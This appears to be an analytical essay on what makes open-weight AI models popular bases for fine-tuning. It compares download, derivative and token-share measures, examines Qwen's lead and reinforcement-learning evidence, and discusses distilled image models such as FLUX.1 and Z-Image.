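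Across all of Hugging Face, not just recent language models, the download rankings differ greatly from the derivative rankings. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found that only one of the ten most-downloaded repositories in a sample was labeled for text generation. According to The AI Wire, thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models date from 2022 and none from 2026. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%.

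One of these small models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about 85 every second. It is an embedding model, which turns a passage of text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Search software uses these lists to find relevant documents. Most people whose searches depend on the model have probably never heard of it, and few of its downloads can come from someone newly deciding to use it.

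### Tokens served favour large models

A third measure is how much text a model processes. The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from customers' software to models hosted by many companies and counts the tokens. DeepSeek does far better on this measure than on number of derivatives. Lambert and Brand report that its V3 and R1 models handled up to 75.6% of the tokens processed by open-weight models in June 2025, and that DeepSeek still had 31.1% in January 2026.

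DeepSeek has about half as many derivatives as Mistral in the mid-2026 snapshot, although it passed Mistral in downloads in January 2026 (128.2 million to 124.3 million). Lambert and Brand attribute its position to heavy use of a few flagship models rather than a broad range of derivatives.

DeepSeek's flagship models may be easy to fine-tune for anyone with the right equipment. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 335 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, and a hobbyist's graphics card could not hold a tenth of that. In the terms used earlier, these models are obstructed by their size, but a low count of public derivatives is not evidence that they are fragile or resistant. Some companies have probably fine-tuned them without publishing the results.

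Llama, by contrast, kept attracting derivatives after OpenRouter's customers had largely stopped using the original models. Meta's share of OpenRouter's open-weight tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero that August, yet Llama models were still the base for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026.

That zero is approximate, because Lambert and Brand had figures only for the ten most-used open models each month. This limit also undercounts Qwen, whose users are spread across many models. Longpre and colleagues criticise OpenRouter's data more generally, arguing that it covers a limited range of models and users and overrepresents models that customers cannot easily reach through another service.

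Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 3 August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google in OpenRouter's weekly text requests, a ranking that included closed models. Google had led for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens that month had open weights. Mozilla notes that these figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter, so they leave out people who run models on their own machines.

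Model rankings can also change much faster on OpenRouter than in the derivative counts. Xiaomi released the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it was processing 27.2% of the open-weight tokens. A customer can switch models by changing one line of code, whereas a developer who switches base models has to repeat the fine-tuning.

### Fitness depends on the measure

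The selection term in Price's equation can change sign depending on whether models are weighted by derivatives or downloads. Suppose an embedding model has a fine-tunability score of 0.4, with 10 derivatives and a million downloads, and a language model scores 0.8, with 500 derivatives and ten thousand downloads. Their unweighted average score is 0.6. Weighting by derivatives raises the average to 0.79, so the selection term is +0.19. Weighting by downloads lowers it to 0.40, so the term is −0.20.

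The negative result does not mean that anybody avoids tunable models, since the people who download the embedding model don't train it.

People who use a model without fine-tuning it may still want another kind of stability. Suppose a company has used an embedding model to convert ten million documents into lists of numbers. Lists from a different model could not be compared with the stored ones, so switching to a slightly better model would mean converting every document again. Fixed weights also help a programmer whose tests depend on getting the same output every time. This may be one reason models from 2022 still fill the download rankings.

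A model can be this stable whether its weights are easy or hard to train. Its published weights could stay the same for four years and be very easy to fine-tune, and existing users would lose nothing when someone else made a derivative. A model that is fragile under training could serve them just as well. The three senses of "hard to modify" mostly don't matter to people who never train the model, except that fragile weights may degrade more when someone quantizes them.

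The measure also matters for inheritance through training recipes, because makers can respond only to the figures they watch. Alibaba's August statement advertised both downloads and derivatives, so the company would presumably notice a drop in derivatives. A maker that judges success by tokens served would not see that drop. DeepSeek could probably release a flagship model that was much harder to fine-tune than its predecessor and see little change in its share of OpenRouter's traffic.

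## Is ease of fine-tuning the reason people choose a base model?

Derivative counts show which base models developers picked, but not why. A model that is easy to fine-tune could have the same count as one that appears in many tutorials. The simplest way to distinguish between these reasons is to ask developers how they chose.

### What developers say about their choices

In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people who had each published between 4 and 2,500 models on Hugging Face. The interviews are now mostly of historical interest, because the site then held about 60,000 models and the most popular design was BERT, an early text model from Google. Most of the interviewees fine-tuned existing models, and they commonly picked ones from large companies such as Google and Meta because, they said, these companies had cleaned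 their training data carefully and the models were "straightforward to fine-tune".

Other answers from the same interviews suggest that ease of fine-tuning was only one of several reasons. Almost all the interviewees said popularity mattered. One took a large number of downloads as a sign of a good starting point, and another avoided unusual designs even when their reported performance was higher. When asked about problems with reusing models, ten of the twelve mentioned missing information, nine mentioned performance below the published figures, and only one mentioned designs that were hard to adapt.

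Perhaps few developers cared about fine-tunability, or perhaps most popular models were easy enough to fine-tune that nobody had to think about it. Some interviewees did treat fine-tunability as a basic requirement and cared little about a model's maintenance or quality scores as long as they could fine-tune it.

The interviewees also considered ease of fine-tuning late in the decision. They usually settled on a design first, then narrowed the candidates using popularity and other published details. After that, they downloaded a few models, fine-tuned them and compared the results. If the hobbyist tries only the three most-downloaded models that fit on the graphics card, they won't build on the fourth, even if it is the easiest of all to fine-tune.

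Some users choose a base model for reasons that have little to do with fine-tuning. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise researchers to start with small, open models, mainly so that others can repeat their analyses. They do recommend checking how a maker has already fine-tuned a model, but that is a separate question from how well the model responds to further training.

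### What popular models have in common

People can be wrong about why they chose a model, so it helps to look at which features go with popularity. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,909 Hugging Face models on 31 features, such as file size, licence and the number of code examples. Model card length was the best predictor of popularity. The median card had 451 words among the most-downloaded tenth of models and 234 among the bottom 80%. Given one popular and one unpopular model, a statistical model using 26 of the features would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time.

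None of the 31 features measures how a model responds to training, so popularity is fairly predictable without that information. Fine-tunability may still matter, since makers who document their models well may also train them well. Makers probably also write longer model cards for models they expect to be popular. The study measured popularity by downloads and likes, which can differ greatly from the number of derivatives.

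In *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that among the 15,000 most-downloaded models in October 2023, those with more downloads tended to have more fine-tuned descendants, but the relationship was weak. The slope on logarithmic scales was 0.15, so a model with ten times the downloads would have only about 1.4 times as many descendants. Other factors must account for most of the variation. Fine-tunability could be one, but so could a model's purpose, because people download many models that they have no reason to train.

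### Rival explanations for Qwen's lead

Alibaba's Qwen family is the natural test case because it has recently attracted the most new derivatives. Several explanations for this lead don't involve how easy the models are to fine-tune.

Qwen models may simply be better. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can create a large lead in adoption, because people tend to choose the best model available. If a hundred developers consult the same ranking and take the top model that fits their hardware, all hundred will choose a model that scores 71 over one that scores 70. But general quality cannot be the whole explanation. DeepSeek V3 was the model that put Chinese open models ahead of American ones in Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, yet DeepSeek has relatively few derivatives. Quality probably matters most among models small enough for developers to afford to train.

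Qwen's range of sizes is important because a hobbyist with almost any graphics card can find a Qwen model that fits. The Qwen3 family has 66 models. In May 2026, Lambert and Brand listed the ten most-downloaded language models in each of seven size classes, from under a billion parameters to over 250 billion. Qwen models appear in every class and take 27 of the 70 places, including seven of the ten between 1 and 5 billion parameters. Llama models take 16 places, with none below a billion.

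A permissive licence probably helps a model get chosen but cannot explain much by itself. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them, but Mistral released its early models under the same licence and still lost its lead. Laufer and colleagues also found derivatives that appear to breach their parent models' licences, which suggests that many developers ignore licence terms.

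Steady releases also don't fully explain adoption. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, Qwen3 in April 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and Lambert and Brand describe Qwen2.5 as pivotal. But Google and Mistral also kept releasing models, and their adoption stagnated relative to Qwen's. Meta released little over the last year of the study, yet its models still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives.

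Training software and tutorials may matter more than either. Jones and colleagues found that over 80% of the descendants of base models that worked with more than one software library used Transformers, Hugging Face's own library. All the major makers support Transformers, so it gives Qwen no particular advantage, but a tutorial usually names one model, and many readers will use it. Research papers can have the same effect. Once Qwen had become the usual choice for reinforcement learning experiments, a student who wanted to compare results with earlier papers had a good reason to use it too.

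### How popularity can feed on itself

When developers copy one another, a popular model gains more derivatives because it already has many. Network scientists call this preferential attachment. In the simplest version, the probability that a new developer picks a model is proportional to the number of derivatives the model already has.

Suppose models A and B are equally easy to fine-tune and start with one derivative each. The first new developer is equally likely to pick either. If they pick A, A has two of the three derivatives, so the next developer picks A with probability 2/3. If that developer also picks A, the one after picks A with probability 3/4.

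This process makes every possible split equally likely. When the two models have 100 derivatives between them, A is equally likely to have 3, 50 or 97. In 50 of the 99 possible splits, the leading model has at least 75 derivatives, at least three times as many as its equally tunable rival. If developers tossed a coin instead of copying one another, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a million times.

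Copying can also magnify a real preference. Suppose B is slightly easier to fine-tune, so each of its existing derivatives attracts new developers at a 10% higher rate than each of A's. If both models start with one derivative, then ignoring chance, B's count grows as A's count to the power 1.1, and B has about 2,000 derivatives when A has 1,000. But if A starts with ten derivatives and B with one, A has 10,000 by the time B reaches 2,000, and anyone judging by those counts would conclude that developers preferred A.

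The real repository is less stable than this simple model, and an early lead doesn't protect a model for long when better ones keep arriving. Jones and colleagues compared lists of the 1,000 most-downloaded models at four dates between June 2022 and April 2024, and about half the models on the list were replaced from one date to the next. Over the whole period, 2,535 models appeared on it, compared with 1,127 packages on the equivalent list for NPM, a repository of JavaScript software. The maker whose models have the most new derivatives has also changed twice.

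A maker's reputation can still carry over to its next release. A week after its release, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B had 19 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its size class had at the same age, according to Lambert and Brand. Few people could have fine-tuned it and compared it with its rivals by then. New Qwen releases also attract many downloads in their first week, though part of Qwen's reputation may come from how easy its earlier models were to adapt.

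### Qwen and Llama under reinforcement learning

The best evidence that fine-tunability contributes to Qwen's lead comes from reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B under identical training on Countdown, a number puzzle. For example, a player might make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

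The researchers traced the difference to four habits, the most important here being checking intermediate results and abandoning a failing approach. Qwen already showed these habits more often before the training. This matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and a model that never checks its work cannot be rewarded for doing so.

To test this explanation, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that displayed the habits. Llama then improved at least as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the right habits, while examples with meaningless filler in place of reasoning left Llama at about 30% to 35%. In another experiment, further pretraining on just 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits also let Llama match Qwen.

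This is a real difference in fine-tunability, at least for one puzzle and two small models. But the difference depended on what the models had already learned to do, and a developer could remove it with a small amount of suitable data. The researchers also didn't measure how much the models' other abilities declined.

In a second set of experiments, reported in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten models on mathematics problems using several kinds of reward, some unrelated to correct answers. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

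| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. At first sight, almost any training seems to improve Qwen.

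Shao and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the model writing Python code while reasoning, even though it could not run the code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in about 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterward. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. If those rates had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 percentage points to overall accuracy, so the answers with code, or those without, must also have become more accurate.

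Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of clipping, a rule in the training method that limits how far each update can change the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word that the model assigns a probability of 0.85. With a limit of 20% in either direction, clipping acts when the probability falls below 0.68 or rises above 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies. Random updates push the probability both ways, but clipping counteracts only the falls, so words that were already likely become more likely.

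### Did Qwen learn, or remember?

Wu and colleagues (not the team that studied popular models) argue that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. If they are right, clipping would strengthen answers that Qwen had memorised.

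The researchers therefore generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, only correct rewards produced steady improvement in Qwen. Random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Qwen still had an advantage over Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With correct rewards, it did better than the best of its 16 attempts before training, while Llama did not. The comparison somewhat favours Qwen, because this Qwen model specialises in mathematics.

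Low starting scores also exaggerate some of the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao and colleagues, and found that the papers reported lower starting scores than those already published for the same models. Wu and colleagues found that one cause is the chat format, because Qwen's base models do much worse when questions are in a chat format they were not trained on. If a model scores 70 on plain questions and 50 in the chat format, training that only teaches it the format will appear to add 20 points.

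Memorisation doesn't seem to explain all the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that random rewards can also help on uncontaminated problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) reports gains on newly generated problems, using checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and training settings.

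Experiments by Mao and colleagues show that models with the same current performance can respond differently to training. Two OLMo checkpoints both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best of several runs reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other. These best results exaggerate what a developer should expect from a single run.

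In another experiment, the researchers compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one trained on 5 billion more tokens of more carefully selected text. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had generated the answers, the earlier one gained an average of 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. As with Llama and Countdown, a relatively small amount of suitable text made a model much more responsive to training.

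Qwen's advantage under correct rewards is probably real, but most of its MATH-500 gains from random rewards are poor evidence that it is easy to fine-tune. A developer who saw only the rising score might not be able to tell the two kinds of gain apart, so contaminated tests could attract people to Qwen by making it look easier to improve than it is.

This advantage is also unlikely to explain most of Qwen's derivatives. The experiments used puzzles and mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. The hobbyist has no such program for chess commentary, so they would train on examples instead. Qwen's rise began with Qwen2.5 in September 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 made this kind of reinforcement learning popular in early 2025. The advantage may have strengthened Qwen's lead among researchers after that.

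### Are Qwen's small models overtrained?

Qwen's small models would be a surprising choice for developers who mainly wanted ease of fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues found that OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune after about 2,500 tokens of pretraining per parameter. Wu and colleagues report that Alibaba has pretrained Qwen models on up to 36 trillion tokens. The smaller models may not all have been trained on that many, so the table also shows tokens per parameter for half that amount.

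| Model | Tokens per parameter at 36 trillion | At 18 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21,200 | 10,600 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,500 | 2,250 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,570 | 1,290 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,125 | 560 |

At the full amount, every model up to 14 billion parameters would exceed the tokens-per-parameter ratio at which OLMo-1B began to degrade. At half that amount, the three smallest still would. Qwen3-0.6B would exceed it with 1.5 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B, at about 1,900 tokens per parameter, would not have reached it.

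A simple prediction follows. If the OLMo threshold applies to other models and developers avoid fragile ones, small Qwen models should be unpopular as base models. Instead, Qwen leads the recent derivative counts, mostly through adapters, and its small models account for much of its popularity in downloads. (The derivative counts group models by maker, so they could hide a weak result for one particular size.)

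The first assumption may be wrong. The threshold comes from one small model, and the learning-rate schedule may cause more of the fragility than the number of tokens does. Alibaba also used different data and training settings. If the assumption is wrong, the small Qwen models might not be fragile, and their popularity would not be evidence that ease of fine-tuning is unimportant.

Developers may also accept a fragile model because its other qualities make up for it. Springer and colleagues compared checkpoints of the same model, but developers choose among finished models from different makers. Suppose a small Qwen model scores 64 after fine-tuning, and an unreleased checkpoint from earlier in its pretraining would have scored 66. If the best rival scores 60, developers will still choose Qwen. Overtraining would then have made the model harder to fine-tune without reducing the number of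 models built from it.

Some developers may never notice the damage. The hobbyist would see that the chess commentary had improved but might not test whether the model could still do long division. Fragility would then have little effect on the number of derivatives, even if it made many of them worse.

The large gains under reinforcement learning don't settle whether Qwen is fragile under fine-tuning, because Springer and colleagues did not test that kind of training. A model could learn puzzles quickly from rewards and still forget a lot when fine-tuned on examples. Someone could check this with little compute by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B and other models of its size on several tasks, then comparing how much each learned and forgot. If Qwen were unusually fragile and still had more derivatives than the other models, that would be strong evidence that developers choose base models mainly for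 reasons other than ease of fine-tuning.

### A study that could separate the causes

The clearest test would be for a maker to release two versions of a base model that differ only in how easy they are to fine-tune. Watts and colleagues came close to producing such a pair with their ordinary and low-curvature versions of OLMo-2-1B, which had nearly equal scores before fine-tuning. The maker could publish both versions on the same day, with the same licence and equally detailed model cards, show them in random order, and count the derivatives of each after six months.

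The model cards could include each version's performance after fine-tuning for some pairs and omit it for others. If developers chose the more tunable version more often only when the cards included this information, they would seem to value fine-tunability but have trouble detecting it. If they chose it more often without the information, they must be discovering the difference by trying both versions or hearing from people who had.

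One pair would not be enough, because developers copying each other's choices can by itself give equally tunable models very unequal counts. With ten unrelated pairs, the more tunable version would have the higher count in nine or more only about 1% of the time by chance. The researchers would also need to record which models each developer tried before choosing, since a public count includes only the model the developer chose.

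An observational study would be cheaper but harder to interpret. Researchers could measure how easily a few hundred base models can be fine-tuned, perhaps with the short training trials that Liu, Zhou and Wang used. They could then test whether, among models of similar size, age, licence and quality, this predicts how many derivatives each has. Comparing models from the same maker would remove much of the effect of reputation. It would still be hard to rule out every other difference, such as a popular tutorial for one of the models.

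Makers of image models have unintentionally run something like the first experiment by releasing versions of the same model that differ in how easily people can train them. But those versions also differ in speed, and sometimes in licence.

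## What happened when image models were released in forms that were hard to train?

The fast version of an image model is usually distilled, meaning its maker trained it to imitate a slower model. Most current image generators start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, following a written prompt, until a picture is left. Z-Image, a 6-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Tongyi-MAI team, takes 28 to 50 steps, and its distilled version, Z-Image-Turbo, takes eight. Tongyi-MAI's model card, *Z-Image*, lists ease of fine-tuning as one of the differences between them.

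### How distillation makes a model fast and fragile

An undistilled image model normally runs twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without it. The software then exaggerates the difference between the two results, a technique called classifier-free guidance:

guided result = result without prompt + s × (result with prompt − result without prompt)

If the model predicts 0.4 for part of the picture without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a guidance scale of 3.5 gives 0.75, so the picture follows the prompt more closely. In guidance distillation, the maker trains the model to give the guided result directly, so it needs only one run per step.

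Few-step distillation trains a model to remove noise in a few large steps instead of many small ones. Z-Image runs up to 100 times to make a picture, twice at each of 50 steps. Z-Image-Turbo, which combines both kinds of distillation, runs eight times.

Fine-tuning tends to undo few-step distillation because the standard procedure trains a model for small steps. It adds noise to a finished picture and trains the model to predict what to remove. Under heavy noise, many different pictures could be hidden, and the guess with the lowest average error is a blurry mixture of them. That is good enough for a small step, since later steps supply the detail. A few-step model has to commit to something sharp almost at once, and standard training pulls it back towards the blur. ostris, in *FLUX.1-schnell-training-adapter*, describes each training step as breaking down the model's compression a little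 more. (The name belongs to Jaret Burkett, who develops a training program called AI Toolkit.)

In the terms used earlier, a few-step model is fragile but not resistant. It may learn a woodcut style as quickly as any other model, but lose the ability to produce good images of any kind in four steps. Guidance distillation alone seems to cause less trouble, at least in short training runs, because the model still takes many small steps.

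### FLUX.1 and its thousands of adapters

Black Forest Labs released two open-weight versions of FLUX.1 in August 2024. FLUX.1-dev is guidance-distilled and has a non-commercial licence. FLUX.1-schnell can generate an image in one to four steps, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. Anyone who wanted to adapt FLUX.1 had to accept either dev's restrictive licence or the loss of schnell's speed during training.

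Developers still published thousands of adapters for FLUX.1-dev. By October 2024, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]* listed 6,168 adapters and 214 full fine-tunes. The record for one such adapter, Alfred126's *FLUX-d-mwdb*, gave the total as 14,343 adapters by mid-January 2025. Later that year, FLUX.1-dev had more recorded children than any other of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues catalogued.

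FLUX.1-dev's non-commercial licence was probably less of an obstacle than it sounds. It restricts use of the model but lets people use the pictures commercially, which is enough for an illustrator. It matters more to someone who wants to build a business on a modified model because, as ostris notes, everything trained on FLUX.1-dev inherits its licence terms.

Full fine-tunes made up only about 3% of the derivatives in October 2024, but distillation may not be the main reason. FLUX.1-dev's 12 billion parameters take up about 24 gigabytes at 16 bits each, as much memory as the best consumer graphics cards had at the time, and a full fine-tune needs several times that. An undistilled model of the same size would also have had far more adapters than full fine-tunes.

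The two versions of FLUX.1 offer weak evidence that ease of training mattered. In March 2026, the dev and schnell versions of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1* had similar monthly downloads (779,000 and 670,000), but dev had 12,300 likes and schnell had 4,610. People who only want pictures can use either version, but people who train adapters have a good reason to prefer dev. However, dev's better picture quality could explain the likes just as well, and likes are a poor substitute for a count of derivatives.

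### Why Pony Diffusion's maker avoided FLUX

Pony Diffusion is a series of heavily fine-tuned image models for drawing characters, including cartoon ponies. Version 6 was built on SDXL, an older model from Stability AI. The series' maker chose AuraFlow, an open model from a very small team, as the base for version 7 and kept FLUX as a backup, according to *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow*.

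The maker of Pony Diffusion chose AuraFlow for version 7 because of both licensing and distillation. The maker wanted to earn money from the model, and the licence of FLUX.1-dev ruled it out. That left FLUX.1-schnell, which was distilled to generate pictures in a few steps. Nobody had fine-tuned a model of that kind on anything like the scale of Pony Diffusion, which would use about 10 million pictures. AuraFlow had an Apache 2.0 licence and followed prompts very well. The maker knew that its pictures were less attractive and its software less developed, but expected to deal with both problems.

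Version 7 came out late and fell short of its maker's hopes. *Long path to V7 and beyond* mentions an 18-month wait and describes a problem it calls "prompt locking", in which one word in a prompt forces a style that other words cannot override. For example, asking for a "portrait" produced something like a photograph, even when the rest of the prompt strongly called for a drawing.

The model had also become worse than the original AuraFlow at writing words inside pictures, which its maker attributes to training mostly on pictures without text. This is ordinary forgetting, but the maker had chosen AuraFlow partly to avoid the difficulties of training a distilled model. Undistilled models can be fragile too, and training on 10 million pictures is a severe test for any base model.

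Most of these problems are hard to attribute to the choice of AuraFlow. The maker suspects a mix of causes, including too little training, a new component for reading prompts, and captions that were too uniform. Training at full resolution throughout also took a lot of time. Prompt locking also appeared in Chroma, which another developer built from FLUX.1-schnell.

### Rebuilding FLUX.1-schnell

Chroma's developer made schnell trainable by changing it extensively. According to lodestones, in *Chroma1-Base*, the changes included replacing an oversized component of 3.3 billion parameters with one of 250 million and training on 5 million pictures selected from 20 million. An anonymous donor paid for the main training run. The resulting model has 8.9 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, and its stated purpose is to be a starting point for other people's fine-tunes. It is slower than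 schnell, as its example code uses 40 steps with ordinary guidance, but a separate version called Chroma1-Flash is available for generating pictures quickly.

Chroma shows that people with enough skill and money can deeply modify a distilled model. In *Long path to V7 and beyond*, Pony Diffusion's maker says that Chroma confirmed how hard such training is, and that its own team lacked the necessary engineering skills when it started version 7. The maker is defending its own decision, but it had sponsored Chroma for a long time and so had reason to know the project well.

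Burkett (ostris) had already tried a simpler fix. ComfyUI Wiki's *ostris Releases OpenFLUX.1* reported its release in October 2024. In *OpenFLUX.1*, ostris describes training schnell further until most of the distillation was gone, after many attempts and "spending way too much of my own money on compute". People could then fine-tune the model freely, but it needed ordinary guidance again.

### Training adapters

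Burkett's other repair, a training adapter, preserves the distilled model's speed. *Z-Image-Turbo Training Adapter* explains that one can be made by generating thousands of pictures with the distilled model and then training an adapter on them at a low learning rate. The pictures teach the model nothing new, so the training mainly breaks down the distillation, and the adapter stores that damage separately from the model's own weights.

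Suppose W is the distilled weights, D is the change made by the training adapter, and N is a new adapter that a hobbyist is training to draw chess pieces as woodcuts. The hobbyist trains with W + D + N and adjusts only N. Because D has already removed the distillation, N learns little except the woodcut style. The hobbyist then drops D and makes pictures with W + N, at close to the original speed and quality.

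The method works for short training runs on a style or a character. Burkett calls it a hack because a long run still breaks down the distillation, and the images show visible faults once the user removes D. The hosting company RunComfy's guide, *Z Image Turbo LoRA Training*, therefore recommends the training adapter to people who want to keep the eight-step speed. For longer fine-tunes, it suggests a version of Turbo with the distillation trained out.

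Users also try to fix other drawbacks of distillation. A distilled model tends to give similar pictures for the same prompt, and *Z-Image-Turbo-SDA* is an adapter meant to restore the variety that Turbo lost.

### Z-Image before and after its base version

Tongyi-MAI released Z-Image-Turbo, a fast distilled model, on 26 November 2025 and the undistilled base model, Z-Image, in January 2026. Until then, people who wanted to train the model had only Turbo. In *Z-Image-De-Turbo*, Burkett gave two reasons for de-distilling Turbo instead of using the base model: it "wasnt released yet" and "I am impatient".

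Another user, IxMxAMAR, asked for even a rough release date in *Any updates on the Base and Edit models?*. One reply recommended switching to FLUX.2 klein 9B, a rival model from Black Forest Labs, because its base and distilled versions were both already available. Another user tried it and went back to Turbo, complaining that klein drew people with extra arms and fingers. A third objected to its licence. In these few comments, one person treated a trainable base as a reason to switch, while another cared more about picture quality.

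The release of the undistilled Z-Image did not lead to a surge in derivatives. *Z Image DreamBooth LoRA*, by linoyts, shows 90 adapters by mid-March 2026, and the official model card listed 146 by August. The table compares that card with an early one for FLUX.1-dev.

| Model | Date of count | Adapters | Full fine-tunes | Quantized copies | Merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | October 2024 | 6,168 | 214 | 13 | 2 |
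| Z-Image | August 2026 | 146 | 68 | 17 | 2 |

Z-Image had been out at least twice as long, yet it had about one-fortieth as many adapters. Its maker advertised it as a good base for training, while FLUX.1-dev was distilled and had a non-commercial licence. Ease of training was clearly not enough to make a model popular. But Z-Image faced more competitors, and it shared its audience with Turbo, which was already well known and made better-looking pictures.

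Full fine-tunes were a much larger share of the total for Z-Image, at 29%. This is consistent with distillation discouraging deep modification, but Z-Image is also half the size of FLUX.1-dev, so a full fine-tune takes much less compute.

tsqn's *Z-Image-Turbo FP32 / FP16 / BF16 EMA-ONLY & FULL* shows that Turbo had 32 fine-tunes by mid-December 2025, less than three weeks after its release. That is almost half as many as the undistilled version, Z-Image, had after about seven months. The comparison favors Turbo because interest is highest just after a launch. Z-Image gained 90 adapters in its first two months and only 56 in the next five. The "fine-tune" label is also unreliable. Hugging Face applies it to tsqn's own upload, which appears to be a set of copies of Turbo at different numerical precisions. A fair comparison would exclude such copies and count fine-tunes of both versions at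 the same age. Turbo's early figure also doesn't show which version has more derivatives today.

### Releasing a trainable version and a fast one together

There was no such wait for FLUX.2 klein, because Black Forest Labs published its undistilled versions alongside the fast ones. The company's *FLUX.2 Klein Training* recommends the undistilled versions for fine-tuning. The smaller one has 4 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, and needs at least 12 gigabytes of graphics memory. Batifol (2026), in *Fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] with a LoRA under 60 minutes*, estimates that training an adapter for it takes about an hour on a high-end consumer card, or costs about $0.50 on a rented one.

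Users of klein can get this without giving up speed. Barath, in *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B*, trained an adapter on the undistilled base version to imitate yarn art and found that it also worked on the distilled four-step version. Derivative counts for the two versions are therefore a poor guide to which one people prefer, because an adapter recorded under the base version may only be used with the distilled one.

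In June 2026 the American company Krea officially adopted this division of labour for its Krea 2 model. It tells users to train adapters on Raw, the undistilled version, and then run them on Turbo, the eight-step version. Posting on Krea's behalf, vicc (2026) says that the company had always missed undistilled models and that makers rarely release them.

Even so, some people kept training the fast version directly. Burkett made a training adapter for Krea 2 Turbo, and in *Krea-2-Turbo Training Adapter*, ostris suggests that training on Turbo could give better results than training on Raw. The adapter had 20,108 downloads in a month, but the number of users could be much smaller because training software may download it automatically. A similar adapter for the distilled klein, kigland's *flux2 klein 4b training adapter*, had only 12 downloads.

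### Light changes and deep ones

Distillation did little to prevent light fine-tuning of these models. The klein guide suggests 1,500 to 3,000 training steps for an adapter, and a user in the Z-Image discussion described training one on 66 pictures. Pony Diffusion's 10 million pictures would take thousands of times as many steps if each step used one picture. A run of a few thousand steps can finish before it seriously damages the distillation, especially with a training adapter, but millions of steps would erase it.

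An adapter made on an undistilled base can also often get the speed of the distilled version, as Barath's did. A deep fine-tune changes the weights so much that a developer who wants speed may have to distil the new model from scratch, which is difficult. *LADD Distillation* (vionwinnie, 2026) describes more than 33 experiments on cutting a 6-billion-parameter image model from 50 steps to four. The main training run after them still failed because the model began producing nearly the same picture every time.

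Since most derivatives of image models are adapters, a maker can release a model that is bad for deep training and hardly see the effect in its derivative count. The loss may show up later. When Pony Diffusion's maker chose AuraFlow, FLUX lost a single direct derivative, but it also lost every adapter that people would go on to make for version 7. A base model with fifty deep fine-tunes, each with two hundred adapters of its own, has ten thousand indirect descendants, more than FLUX.1-dev had adapters in October 2024. (The fifty and the two hundred are invented.)

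FLUX.1-dev is good evidence that a popular model can overcome a restrictive licence, but weaker evidence that popularity outweighs difficulty in training, because its thousands of successful adapters suggest that light training was not very difficult. Schnell and Z-Image-Turbo are better evidence that popularity outweighs difficulty, because both lost their speed under ordinary training and people still wanted them enough to spend their own money and time on repairs.

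Those repairs make it harder to test whether ease of fine-tuning makes a model popular. Developers are more likely to write a training adapter for a model that many people already use. A researcher who measured ease of training a year after release, using the best available tools, might therefore find that popular models were easier to train even if their popularity came first. The study proposed earlier would have to test the original weights with standard methods, preferably in the week of release.

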